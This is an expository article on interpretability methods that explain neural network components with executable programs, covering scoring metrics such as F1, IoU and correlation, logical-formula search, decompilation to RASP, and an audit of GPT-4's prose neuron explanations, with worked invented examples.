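# Programs as Explanations: Code That Predicts the Activations of Neural Network Components

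## What it means for a program to explain part of a network

Training sets the numbers in a neural network, but nobody writes down what each part is for. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards. One method is to ask a language model to write a short program that predicts how strongly a part of the network responds to a given input. If the predictions match the part's real behaviour on inputs that weren't used to write the program, the program is a candidate explanation of that part. Such a program is called an executable explanation, meaning a hypothesis that anyone can run. The network being studied is the subject model, the part is a component, and the language model that writes the program is the explainer.

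Code can make an explanation's predictions more definite than prose does. If the explanation is "this neuron responds to days of the week", each reader has to decide whether "Tues" counts, whereas a program returns a number for it. For much the same reason, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, after auditing prose explanations, that a programming language might be the better medium.

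### Neurons, features and attention heads

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Components compute new numbers from those lists. A component's activation is its output on a given input.

A neuron is the simplest case. At each token it multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds the products and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, which gives one number. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, points out that this number is continuous rather than yes-or-no, and that its usual level differs between neurons, so one may usually be near 0 and another near 3. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. A program that returns 1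 for a full stop and 0 for anything else would predict this neuron well. It would not describe the neuron's effect, which might be to make a capital letter more likely or to keep count of sentences.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and this is why researchers also look at sparse-autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which learns to rebuild the subject model's internal numbers from a few active units out of a very large pool. Each unit is a feature and corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state. In the basic design its activation is

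activation = max(0, w · x + b)

where x is the internal state at one token, and w and b are numbers that the autoencoder learns. Anything below zero becomes zero, so a feature is off for most tokens. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One of them responds to mentions and descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

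For each token in a text, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the text's tokens. These weights determine how much the token draws on each of them. The head computes two short lists of numbers for every token, a query and a key, and the better one token's query matches another's key, the larger the weight between them. For a text of n tokens, the weights form an n-by-n table called the attention map. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) found in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* that many heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, put most of their weight on the first token, whatever the text is about. A program for such a head needs little more than a line that fills the first column of the table.

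*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats a component that outputs a single number as a function from input to activation, and defines an explanation as an approximation of that function that a person can understand. The paper excludes attention heads because a head's output is a table, but the definition extends to them easily enough.

### From recorded activations to a tested program

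The researcher first runs the subject model on a body of text, records the component's activation at every token, and sets part of the record aside as held-out inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues insist on this separation. It matters for code because a program could simply list the examples in its prompt with their activations, which would score perfectly on those examples but be useless on new text.

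The full record is far too long for a prompt, so the explainer receives a summary, and the choice of summary affects its hypothesis. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes an OpenAI study of neurons in which researchers ran 50,000 texts through the model and used the 20 with the highest activations to generate each explanation. A neuron that also responds weakly to a dozen other things will look more selective in those 20 texts than it is. Hayes and colleagues similarly keep only the largest 2.5 percent of the weights for attention heads.

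The explainer then returns a program, and the researcher runs it on inputs that were not in the prompt. Some programs crash, and Hayes and colleagues give those a score of zero. For the rest, a formula compares the predicted activations with the recorded ones. A prose explanation is not executable, so another language model, the simulator, reads the text and guesses the activations. The score then depends partly on how well the simulator guesses.

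A program with a mediocre score can be revised. Hayes and colleagues show the explainer the inputs on which its program did best and worst, ask for one revision, and keep whichever version scores higher on held-out text. If no version does better than a trivial rule, it makes sense to reject the hypothesis.

Passing shows only that a program can predict a component's activations. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that a useful predictor need not correspond to any variable the model uses. OpenAI similarly noted that its prose explanations describe correlations, so even a high-scoring one may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. To learn whether the program can replace the component, researchers have to substitute its output for the component's in the running model, which is a separate and more demanding test.

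### An invented example: the weekday neuron

The neuron, the program and the counts in this example are invented. Suppose the summary shows high activations on "Monday", "Thursday" and "Sunday" in assorted sentences, and the explainer answers with five lines of Python:

```python
def predict(tokens):
    days = {"monday", "tuesday", "wednesday", "thursday",
            "friday", "saturday", "sunday"}
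    words = [t.strip().lower() for t in tokens]
    return [1 if w in days else 0 for w in words]
```

The function removes spaces from each token, lowercases it, and returns 1 if the token is the name of a day and 0 otherwise. The neuron's activations are graded, so the researcher has to choose a threshold above which the neuron counts as firing. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as firing, while Oikarinen and colleagues count a fixed top fraction of activations, such as the highest 5 percent.

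With the threshold, the neuron fires on 20 of 1,000 held-out tokens. The program predicts that it will fire on 25 tokens, including 18 of those 20.

| | Neuron fires | Neuron silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program returns 1 | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Program returns 0 | 2 | 973 | 975 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the program's positive predictions that are right, here 18/25 = 0.72. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the program predicted, here 18/20 = 0.90. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.72 × 0.90 / (0.72 + 0.90) = 0.80. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens where both the program and the neuron are positive divided by the number where at least one is, or 18 / (18 + 7 + 2) = 0.67. Since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), the two scores always rank programs in the same order. Some authors treat the neuron as the prediction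 and the concept as the truth, which swaps precision and recall.

When a component rarely fires, plain accuracy depends mostly on the tokens where it doesn't fire. Here the program and the neuron agree on 991 of 1,000 tokens, but a program that always returns 0 would agree on 980.

Precision and recall can also each mislead on their own. A program that returned 1 only for the word "Monday" could have perfect precision, and one that returned 1 for every token would have perfect recall. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this by taking concept labels that fitted a neuron and either deleting a random half of the positive labels or doubling their number by adding random ones. A score should fall after either change. Recall never fell when they added labels, and precision fell for only 46 percent of neurons when they deleted them. F1 and IoU fell for more than 93 percent of neurons in both tests.

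Individual errors are more useful to the explainer than the totals. One of the seven false alarms is the token "Sunday" in "she writes for the Sunday Times", where the program returns 1 but the neuron is inactive. The neuron may respond to days as dates and not inside names, in which case the code should return 0 when the next token starts with a capital letter. One of the two misses is "Tues" in "the shop shuts early on Tues". Adding short forms to the list would fix this, but the function lower-cases everything, so "sat" and "sun" would cause new false alarms on "the cat sat" and "the sun". The program would have to check for a capital letter before lower-casing. Both repairs are new hypotheses, and the tokens that prompted them no longer count as held-out, so the revised program has to be tested on new tokens.

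Huang and colleagues examined a neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, that had been explained as "days of the week". The neuron also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came right after the word "on", and when it failed to fire on a day, that day did not follow "on". A program that only checks a list of days would get this neuron wrong, however complete the list. Both kinds of error suggest that the previous token matters, and a rule about "on" is easy to write in code.

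The choice of test inputs also matters. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of rule-discovery games, adapts a 1987 scheme by Klayman and Ha that sorts tests by whether the input fits the hypothesis and whether it fits the true rule. False alarms, which fit only the hypothesis, and misses, which fit only the true rule, both refute the hypothesis. A researcher who tests the weekday program only on the words "Monday" to "Sunday" can find false alarms but will never see misses such as "Tues" and "Facebook". Held-out text therefore has to include plenty of tokens on which the program returns 0.

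### Graded activations

The weekday function is a classifier that returns yes or no. A scoring function predicts the size of the activation, for instance 8 for a day after "on" and 4 for a day elsewhere. Two measures are common for this kind of prediction. In their formulas, a is the recorded activation, p is the predicted activation, and averages are over all test tokens.

correlation = average of (a − mean a)(p − mean p) / (spread of a × spread of p)

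normalized mean squared error = average of (a − p)² / average of a²

Spread here means the standard deviation. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. An error of 0 is perfect, and a program that always returns 0 has an error of exactly 1. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of functions with known definitions, counts a numeric program as successful if its error is below 0.1.

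A second invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 4 and 8, and three programs each produce predictions of these values.

| Program's output | IoU (above zero = firing) | Correlation | Normalized error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.725 |
| 0, 0, 2, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 8, 4 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

All three programs have the same IoU. Correlation ignores scale, so the program that returns exactly half of every activation has a perfect correlation, even though its squared error is well above the FIND threshold. The last program swaps the strong and weak tokens. It has a lower error than the plain yes/no program but also a lower correlation, so which of the two looks better depends on the measure.

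*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tests that kind of reversal under controlled conditions. It uses 80 synthetic features with three levels of activation (high, middle and zero) and pairs each correct explanation with one that swaps high and middle. Both explanations mark the same inputs as active, so a score that reduces every activation to yes or no is the same for both. Oikarinen and colleagues found that graded scores also did better on neurons whose function they knew in advance. On a scale where 1 means every correct explanation outranks every wrong one, correlation averaged 0.88, while F1 and IoU both averaged 0.81. They attribute the difference to the information lost by applying a threshold. For attention maps, where every entry is a weight, researchers use a graded form of IoU.

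A classifier is still useful because it is shorter and easier to check by eye, and it may lose very little information when a component is either clearly on or clearly off.

### Code as explanation, code as experiment

Language models write a good deal of code in interpretability research, but much of it is not itself an explanation of the network. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA, an agent that investigates units in vision models. The agent is prompted to write Python experiments that generate some images, edit others, and record the activations. When it is confident, it must stop writing code and return its explanation of the unit, which consists of a short description and a label.

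Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, take the same approach to language models. Their agents share a Python environment and test each hypothesis on 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls. One top-ranked hypothesis was "Informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts". A person or model using that phrase to predict the feature's activation on a new sentence has to judge what counts as informal French.

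The result in Hayes and colleagues' work is a Python function that takes a sentence and returns an attention map, without anyone having to interpret anything in between. For some of its functions, the FIND benchmark requires both a description in words and a program, and it scores the program by comparing its outputs with those of the true function.

It is less clear whether a program counts as an explanation when it relies on other learned systems. Hayes and colleagues let their programs call spaCy, a language-processing library whose grammatical labels come from trained models. A rule such as "attend to the verb" is then one readable line of code, but what counts as a verb depends on a second network that the program does not explain.

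## Programs found by search or read from weights, from 2020 on

Researchers produced executable explanations before language models could write them. In 2020, they used search to find small logical formulas for neurons. Others later wrote the test for a component by hand, or trained networks whose weights convert directly into code. These methods didn't need a language model to write the explanation, but each had other requirements, and large pretrained models meet few of them.

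### Logical formulas over labelled concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection, a simpler method that gives a neuron the one label from a fixed list that best matches its activity. They let the labels combine through AND, OR and NOT. They mainly studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes. The labels came from images annotated pixel by pixel for 1,105 concepts, such as water, railing or the colour blue, so each label works as a function that returns 1 or 0 for a pixel. Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as firing on the top 0.5 percent of its activations, to make its activity binary too. A formula's score is the intersection over union (IoU) between the pixels where the formula is true and the pixels where the neuron fires.

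There are too many possible formulas to try them all. If AND, OR or AND NOT can join each new concept to the rest, there are about 12 billion ways to write a formula of three concepts, and the researchers wanted formulas of up to ten. They used beam search, which scores all single concepts, keeps the best ten, and joins every concept to each of those ten, making about 33,000 new candidates. It again keeps the best ten and repeats until the formulas reach the maximum length.

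The mean IoU across neurons rose 68 percent, from 0.059 with a single concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Formulas longer than that added little. Unit 106 illustrates the gain from adding concepts. Network Dissection labels it "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A three-concept formula adds other sports venues and reaches 0.12. The ten-concept formula, which also includes tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields and railings, reaches 0.17. The neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest single concept available.

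An IoU of 0.099 is still low, equivalent to an F1 score of about 0.18. Some of the improvement is also built in, because the search maximised the same score that is reported. A higher length limit leaves every shorter formula available, so the score on the same data can hardly fall.

Mu and Andreas then read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen neurons. They judged that 69 percent described some meaningful combination, while 31 percent fired for at least some unrelated things. The objects in one meaningful formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", seem unrelated but all have vertical rails. The label list had no entry for vertical rails, so the search could only approximate the concept by naming objects that have them.

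They repeated the exercise on a network for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The concepts were the 2,000 most common words, parts of speech, and the amount of overlap between the two sentences. The formulas exposed crude shortcuts. One neuron fires mainly when "man" appears in the first sentence but not the second, and it pushes the network towards answering "contradiction". The better a formula fitted a neuron in this network, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network, the correlation was positive (0.31). A neuron that a formula fits well may therefore reflect a useful feature or a crude shortcut, depending on the task and on which concepts are available.

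A high score doesn't guarantee a helpful formula either. The best-fitting language neuron among the paper's main examples has an IoU of 0.586. Its formula is satisfied, roughly, when the first sentence contains a noun and the second lacks the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody". Mu and Andreas mark its meaning as unclear. Most sentence pairs satisfy the formula, and it probably scores well because the neuron is active on most of them.

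*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, criticizes Mu and Andreas for doing nothing to validate that the formulas are grounded in the network's behaviour. This seems slightly harsh, because they used the formulas to build new inputs, by pasting in words or image patches, and the network's answers changed in the expected direction. But a formula can pass that test even if it misses most of a neuron's activity.

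Later work improved the search. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) uses a shortcut for scoring candidates that provably never loses the best formula within the beam, although the beam can still discard a partial formula that would have led to a good one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) searches for provably optimal formulas and proves that one can compute IoU from separate counts of the inputs covered by one concept and the inputs covered by several.

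Even with a better search, the formula ignores every activation below the threshold. To address this, the clustered method divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and finds a formula for each. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead changed the test in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Human raters say whether a concept is present in an image, and the score is the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activation across all images, including those that activate it weakly. Rating every image would cost about $600 for one explanation of one neuron. The researchers cut the cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720 by choosing the most informative images and accounting for raters' errors.

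Linear Explanations did best overall in a comparison of popular explanation methods on two vision models. It produces weighted sums such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. A weighted sum is a small program over concepts, and its graded output may partly explain why the method does well. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because Linear Explanations also gets its concept labels from different sources than the other methods do.

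### Tests written by hand

If a researcher already suspects what a component responds to, there is no need to search. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer and picked out four of its 4,096 features. These seemed to respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences, and base64, a way of encoding files as strings of letters, digits and two symbols. For each one they wrote a small test, which they called a proxy, that scores any string s:

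score(s) = log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

P(s) is the probability of the string in ordinary text, which they estimated by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. P(s | context) is its probability in a particular kind of text, such as DNA. For DNA, they assumed a random string in which A, T, C and G each have probability 1/4.

Suppose the tokens "TGG" and "AGT" each make up one token in a million (an invented figure). The probability of their six letters as DNA, (1/4)⁶, is then about 240 million times their probability as ordinary text, (1/1,000,000)², and the natural logarithm of that ratio gives a score of about 19. Adding a space between the two tokens lowers the score to about −4 if the space gets a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, as any character outside the alphabet does in the base64 test. The test would then reject the string, although a biologist would still recognise it as DNA.

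For Arabic and Hebrew, the researchers used Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, because each script has its own blocks of numbers. A feature may respond to the text before a token as well as to the token itself, so they scored several strings ending at that token and kept the highest score.

They then correlated the proxies with the features' activations and found correlations of 0.80 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. They also checked how selective the features were. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the Arabic feature was active. That share was 25 percent where the feature was barely active and 98 percent where it was strongly active, so here too, looking only at the strongest examples makes a component seem more selective than it is.

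Many of the errors were in the proxy tests rather than the features. In the displayed examples where the DNA feature and its test disagreed, the feature was right in all but two cases, and the test had often failed because of a space or punctuation mark. The base64 test was too broad because it accepted hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. The main Arabic feature did not fire on a common prefix meaning "the", but a second Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. A modest correlation can therefore mean that the program is crude, or that the network has split one human concept between several features.

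The researchers say they chose these four because they are easy to define, unlike most features. They mention that a simple test would be difficult to write for text about fantasy games, which has no distinctive alphabet.

### Transformers trained to become Python

A formula or proxy describes a component by its activity. Researchers can also read a program from the weights if the network has a suitable structure. For transformers, most of this work uses RASP, a small programming language from 2021 whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Its `select` operation applies a rule to every pair of tokens and returns a table showing which tokens each one attends to. Its `aggregate` operation uses the table to collect values from the selected tokens. Other operations change the value at each position separately, as a transformer's feed-forward layers do.

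Researchers could already compile a RASP program into transformer weights. Going backwards is harder, because an ordinary transformer stores many quantities on top of each other in the same list of numbers. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, got around this by training a transformer that can't do so. In their design:

- Each quantity is a separate named variable, and each component adds a new variable without overwriting an old one.
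- An attention head reads one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for the values it copies. A learned rule pairs each query value with one key value, and the head copies from the closest match.
- A feed-forward layer is a lookup table.
- Special counting heads add up the number of matches.

These are all discrete choices, but standard training requires quantities that can be adjusted gradually, so the network starts with mixtures of the possible choices. As a setting called the temperature falls during training, each mixture narrows until one option remains. A fixed procedure then turns every head into a Python function.

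In one small task, the input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the network has to output the number that followed that letter earlier. For "a1b2b2a", the answer is 1. The learned program has two heads. The first copies the previous token to each position, so the position holding "1" also stores "a". The second finds a position that stores the current letter and copies the number from that position. This pattern is called an induction head. The program was correct on every held-out example.

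On seven standard exercises with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens, five programs got more than 99 percent accuracy. The worst result was 75.69 percent, for listing tokens in order of frequency. The method also worked on a real language task, finding names of people, places and organisations in news sentences. It scored an F1 of 76.1 there, against 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for a rule that looks only at the word itself. But standard transformers were usually better on the exercises, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training, since for many tasks they could write a perfect program by hand that training didn't find.

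Readability is more debatable. The program for sorting up to eight tokens is about 300 lines long, not counting the table of weights used to choose the final answer. One of its heads attends to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones. Each rule like this is easy to follow, but together they look more like a collection of heuristics than a sorting algorithm.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, retrained programs of this kind and found that the usual accuracy figures, which count individual tokens, overstate how well the programs perform. In the frequency-ranking task, 82.89 percent of tokens were right but only 16.45 percent of complete answers were. For addition, 75.12 percent of tokens and 2.73 percent of complete answers were right.

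One program, which labels each token with the number of times it occurs, had a perfect score on its test sample but returned six when given seven copies of the number 4. The extracted code showed that the program counts seven correctly but can't output it, because the training data contained no example whose answer was seven, so seven was missing from the list of possible outputs. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, which were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven tokens. The code was useful as an explanation here because reading it led to the fix.

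Their other case is less encouraging. On the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the ranking program should put 3 second but puts 4 there again. A line of code correctly counts four 4s. The final step multiplies that count by learned weights, which subtracts 8.584 from the score for answer 3 but only 1.445 from the score for answer 4. Without this contribution, 3 would have scored slightly higher than 4. One can trace the error exactly and still not know why the program uses that count. When they changed the training data and enlarged the network, the new program made a similar mistake with a different number.

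### Recurrent networks as finite-state machines

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, took programs from recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Two functions define such a network:

new state = f(old state, input)

output = g(new state)

If the network has learned an exact rule about whole numbers or bits, its hidden states should fall into separate clusters. The network then behaves as a finite-state machine, a system that moves between a limited set of states according to fixed rules. The method, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that solves the task perfectly and simplifies its weights. It then assigns bits or whole numbers to the clusters, writes f and g as lookup tables, and searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the tables.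 Finally, it puts those formulas inside a Python loop.

For adding two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can encode two bits, and these turned out to be the output digit and the carry. With its variables renamed, the extracted program amounts to this:

```python
def add(first, second):
    carry, result = 0, []
    for x, y in zip(first, second):
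        result.append(x ^ y ^ carry)
        carry = int(x + y + carry > 1)
    return result
```

The `^` operator returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The program adds by the method children learn at school, but in base two. Michaud and colleagues also used a proof-checking tool to show that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, which tests on sampled inputs could not establish.

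MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model in January 2024, solved 30 when it saw examples and had three attempts at writing the code. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo didn't, and neither solved 19. The comparison with a language model is dated, but MIPS's score is still useful evidence about extracting programs from networks. The score is favourable because the researchers had dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. MIPS failed when noise blurred the clusters and when the network stored a continuous quantity, as in the task of finding the most common number in a list.

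In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a specially designed transformer that can handle continuous quantities. Its attention heads only move numbers around, and each small feed-forward unit computes a function of two numbers. They described each head by testing whether it always looks a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value, and each feed-forward unit by searching for a formula. Their programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS, and also handled five continuous tasks, such as a damped oscillator.

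A network trained to return the larger of the last two numbers normally learned to do so with some arithmetic. After Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward units, it learned to point at the larger number and copy it. Both programs compute the same function, so nobody could have determined which one a network used from its inputs and outputs alone.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type transformers in the normal way, without the special design, each on one task. They then rewrote the trained models in a dialect of RASP called D-RASP. Attention in D-RASP is graded, as it is in a real transformer, so little is lost in the rewriting.

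The first step mechanically translates the transformer into a program with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the network, such as from a token through a head in layer 1 and then a head in layer 3. The program reproduces the network exactly if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers between layers, can be replaced by a fixed linear operation. The program can also be very long. For a task of finding the most frequent character, a one-layer network became 56 lines and a four-layer network became 16,201,616 lines.

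In the second step, the researchers replace a part of the program with zero or a constant, and delete the part if the predictions don't change. In practice, a training procedure does this for many parts at once and groups lines together to avoid writing out all 16 million. Where possible, the researchers also replace learned matrices with simple named rules, such as "the key equals the query". Both programs for the most frequent character shrank to three lines. The researchers count a program as faithful if, on at least 90 percent of inputs, it gives the same answers as the network at every position that matters.

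A program for brackets shows what comes out. The network reads a string in which "a" opens a bracket and "b" closes one, with at most four open at a time, and must say which symbols may come next. Each string begins with a start marker. In plain words, the recovered program is:

```text
1. shares  = average of the tokens so far, as a fraction for each symbol
2. scores  = a function of those shares
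3. logits  = the scores, one for each possible next symbol
4. allowed = every symbol whose logit is positive
```

Line 1 is an attention head that gives every token equal weight, and so it measures what fraction of the string each symbol makes up. Line 2 is a feed-forward layer. The researchers fed it sample inputs and found that it allows "a" if the share of "a" minus the share of "b" is less than four times the share of the start marker. It allows "b" if there are more "a"s than "b"s, and allows the string to end if the two are equal. Three strings show the rule at work:

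| String after the marker | Shares of marker, a, b | "a" next? | "b" next? | End? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a a b | 1/4, 2/4, 1/4 | Yes, 1/4 is below 4/4 | Yes | No |
| a a a a | 1/5, 4/5, 0 | No, 4/5 is not below 4/5 | Yes | No |
| a a b b | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | Yes, 0 is below 4/5 | No | Yes |

Attention computes averages and can't count directly, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share is always one divided by the length. Comparing the other shares with it gives the count of open brackets at any length. Line 2 is a weak point in the explanation because it is still a learned function. People inferred the threshold rule from that function's behaviour on 11 sample inputs.

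For the task of copying a string without repeated tokens, the method recovered the same two-step induction head that Friedman and colleagues found, but in a network that was not constrained to be readable.

The method could decompile networks only when they generalised to inputs longer than those they were trained on. Training strings had up to 50 tokens and test strings up to 150. Networks generalised on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and the method succeeded on all eight but on none of the other three. For formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules), networks generalised on 14 of 17, and the method succeeded on 9 of those 14 and on none of the other three.

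Huang, Bakalova and colleagues attribute the failures on networks that don't generalise to the networks themselves, which probably rely on a tangle of heuristics that no short program describes. That is plausible, but the method can also be at fault. It worked for brackets of depth 2, 4 and 12 but failed at depth 3, where it couldn't replace the normalisation steps. The depth-3 network may well have learned much the same rule as the networks for the other depths.

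### What a large pretrained model lacks

*CoSy* (2024), a framework for evaluating descriptions of vision neurons, points out that the formula method requires images with marked regions and applies mainly to convolutional networks. The other methods have equally narrow requirements.

| Method | What it needs | What a large pretrained language model offers |
|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | Data with labels for every concept that might matter | Text with no labels for most of what the model represents |
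| Hand-written tests | Someone who has guessed the concept and can define it in code | Up to millions of features, most of them hard to define |
| Transformers built for conversion | Training from scratch under strict limits | Weights from ordinary training |
| Finite-state extraction | A small recurrent network that does one task perfectly | A transformer that does many tasks imperfectly |
| Decompiling to RASP | A short program behind the whole network, and replaceable normalisation | Grammar, facts and many skills in one network |

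Decompiling comes closest to handling real language models, since it works on normally trained transformers. One obstacle is that the method assumes a separate learned code for each position in the text, as in GPT-2, while most newer models represent position differently. The larger obstacle is the variety of the training data. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues doubt that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, though they suggest that a language model might contain short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads, which other researchers have found in real language models, are the best reason to think so. Anyone can also record as many activations from a real language model as they like, and the Python programs that a language model wrote for attention heads in 2026 started from such recordings.

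## Prose explanations and the demand for a stricter test, 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI published a way to explain neurons without labelled data or a specially designed network. GPT-4 wrote a short English description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored the descriptions. In September, Huang and colleagues tested some of the highest-scoring descriptions more strictly. The descriptions did much worse than their scores suggested, which the researchers attributed partly to the use of English.

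### Simulation scoring

To explain a neuron, OpenAI's researchers ran GPT-2 XL on a large sample of text and picked excerpts where the neuron was most active. GPT-4 read these excerpts, with activations marked, and described what they had in common. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) reports that the sample was 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens and that GPT-4 saw the top five. These figures differ from those of Atkinson and Feucht, who report that it saw the top 20.

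To score an explanation, GPT-4 also acts as the simulator, using the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at every token of a text. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded activations. Correlation suits the task because it ignores scale, and the simulator has no information about whether a strong activation for this neuron is 2 or 20. The researchers also proposed replacing the neuron's output in the running model with the simulator's predictions, but this took a lot of computation, so they mostly relied on correlation.

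The scoring texts are a mixture known as top-and-random, in which half are excerpts with very high activations and half are drawn at random from the corpus. The high-activation excerpts are included because many neurons fire so rarely that a small random sample might contain no firings, leaving nothing to correlate.

More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took this to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanations accounted for most of these neurons' strongest activity. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147, even on top-and-random texts. People still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

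OpenAI's researchers compared the explanations with a token-lookup table, a simple program that stores a neuron's average activation on each token and returns it whenever that token appears. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on "stop" after "don't" and 0 on every other "stop", and a quarter of all "stops" follow "don't". The table returns 2 for every "stop" because it ignores context. A neuron that the table predicts badly is therefore likely to depend on surrounding words, and the researchers found some of their less trivial neurons, including ones for similes, by looking for such cases.

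*Neuron to Graph* (2023) uses two lookup tables as baselines. The first stores the highest activation seen on each token and predicts that the neuron will fire on any token it has fired on before, which favours recall. The second also stores the five preceding tokens and predicts a firing only when the same context recurs, which favours precision.

The explanations were often too broad, like the first table. OpenAI's researchers found a neuron that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), an explanation that covers every "stop" gets a high simulation score for this neuron, even though it wrongly predicts that the neuron fires on "bus stop".

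### The audit of 300 neurons

Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8, and built two sets of test sentences for each. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. If the explanation was correct, the neuron should fire on all of them. For the second, they searched a large corpus for words that the neuron fired on, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each word fitted the explanation.

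They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 percent of them valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones. Most of the mistakes involved explanations about spelling, because a language model processes text as tokens and doesn't directly receive the letters inside them. For these explanations, the researchers checked the sentences with code, using regular expressions, which are patterns that a computer matches against text. If the explanation is "words beginning with an", the pattern `^an` tests whether a word fits.

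The average precision was 0.64, the average recall 0.50 and the average F1 score 0.56. The neurons failed to fire on about a third of the words that fitted their explanations, and half of the words on which they did fire fell outside them. Explanations assigned to neurons at random did much worse, with an F1 score of zero. Among these 300 neurons, a higher simulation score did not go with a higher F1 score (the correlation was −0.1), but all their simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

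The test also counted any activation above zero as firing, so a faint response to an unrelated word was a full miss. This probably lowered the recall, but it can't explain the precision, because a faint response where the explanation predicted firing would have counted as a correct prediction.

Explanations about form, such as spelling, had a precision of 0.78, against 0.62 for the rest. Some of the other errors were systematic. GPT-4 had explained one neuron as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "a negligible impact on the economy" and "a drastic impact on the economy", and the neuron was about as active on the large changes as on the small ones. They inspected 100 explanations with misses, and at least six involved opposites of this kind. More often, the neuron fired on words that were unrelated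 to the explanation but formed a coherent group of their own, as one would expect if single neurons respond to several concepts.

How can an explanation with so many errors have a simulation score above 0.8? Huang and colleagues answer with an example. The explanation is "year 2000 and 2001", but the neuron fires only on "2000". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the simulator gets them right. The mistake can show up only if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". Suppose that 0.1 percent of texts do:

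chance of seeing the mistake = 1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

So the scoring procedure misses the error 99.5 percent of the time. The procedure would need about 3,000 random texts to have a 95 percent chance of including "2001" at least once.

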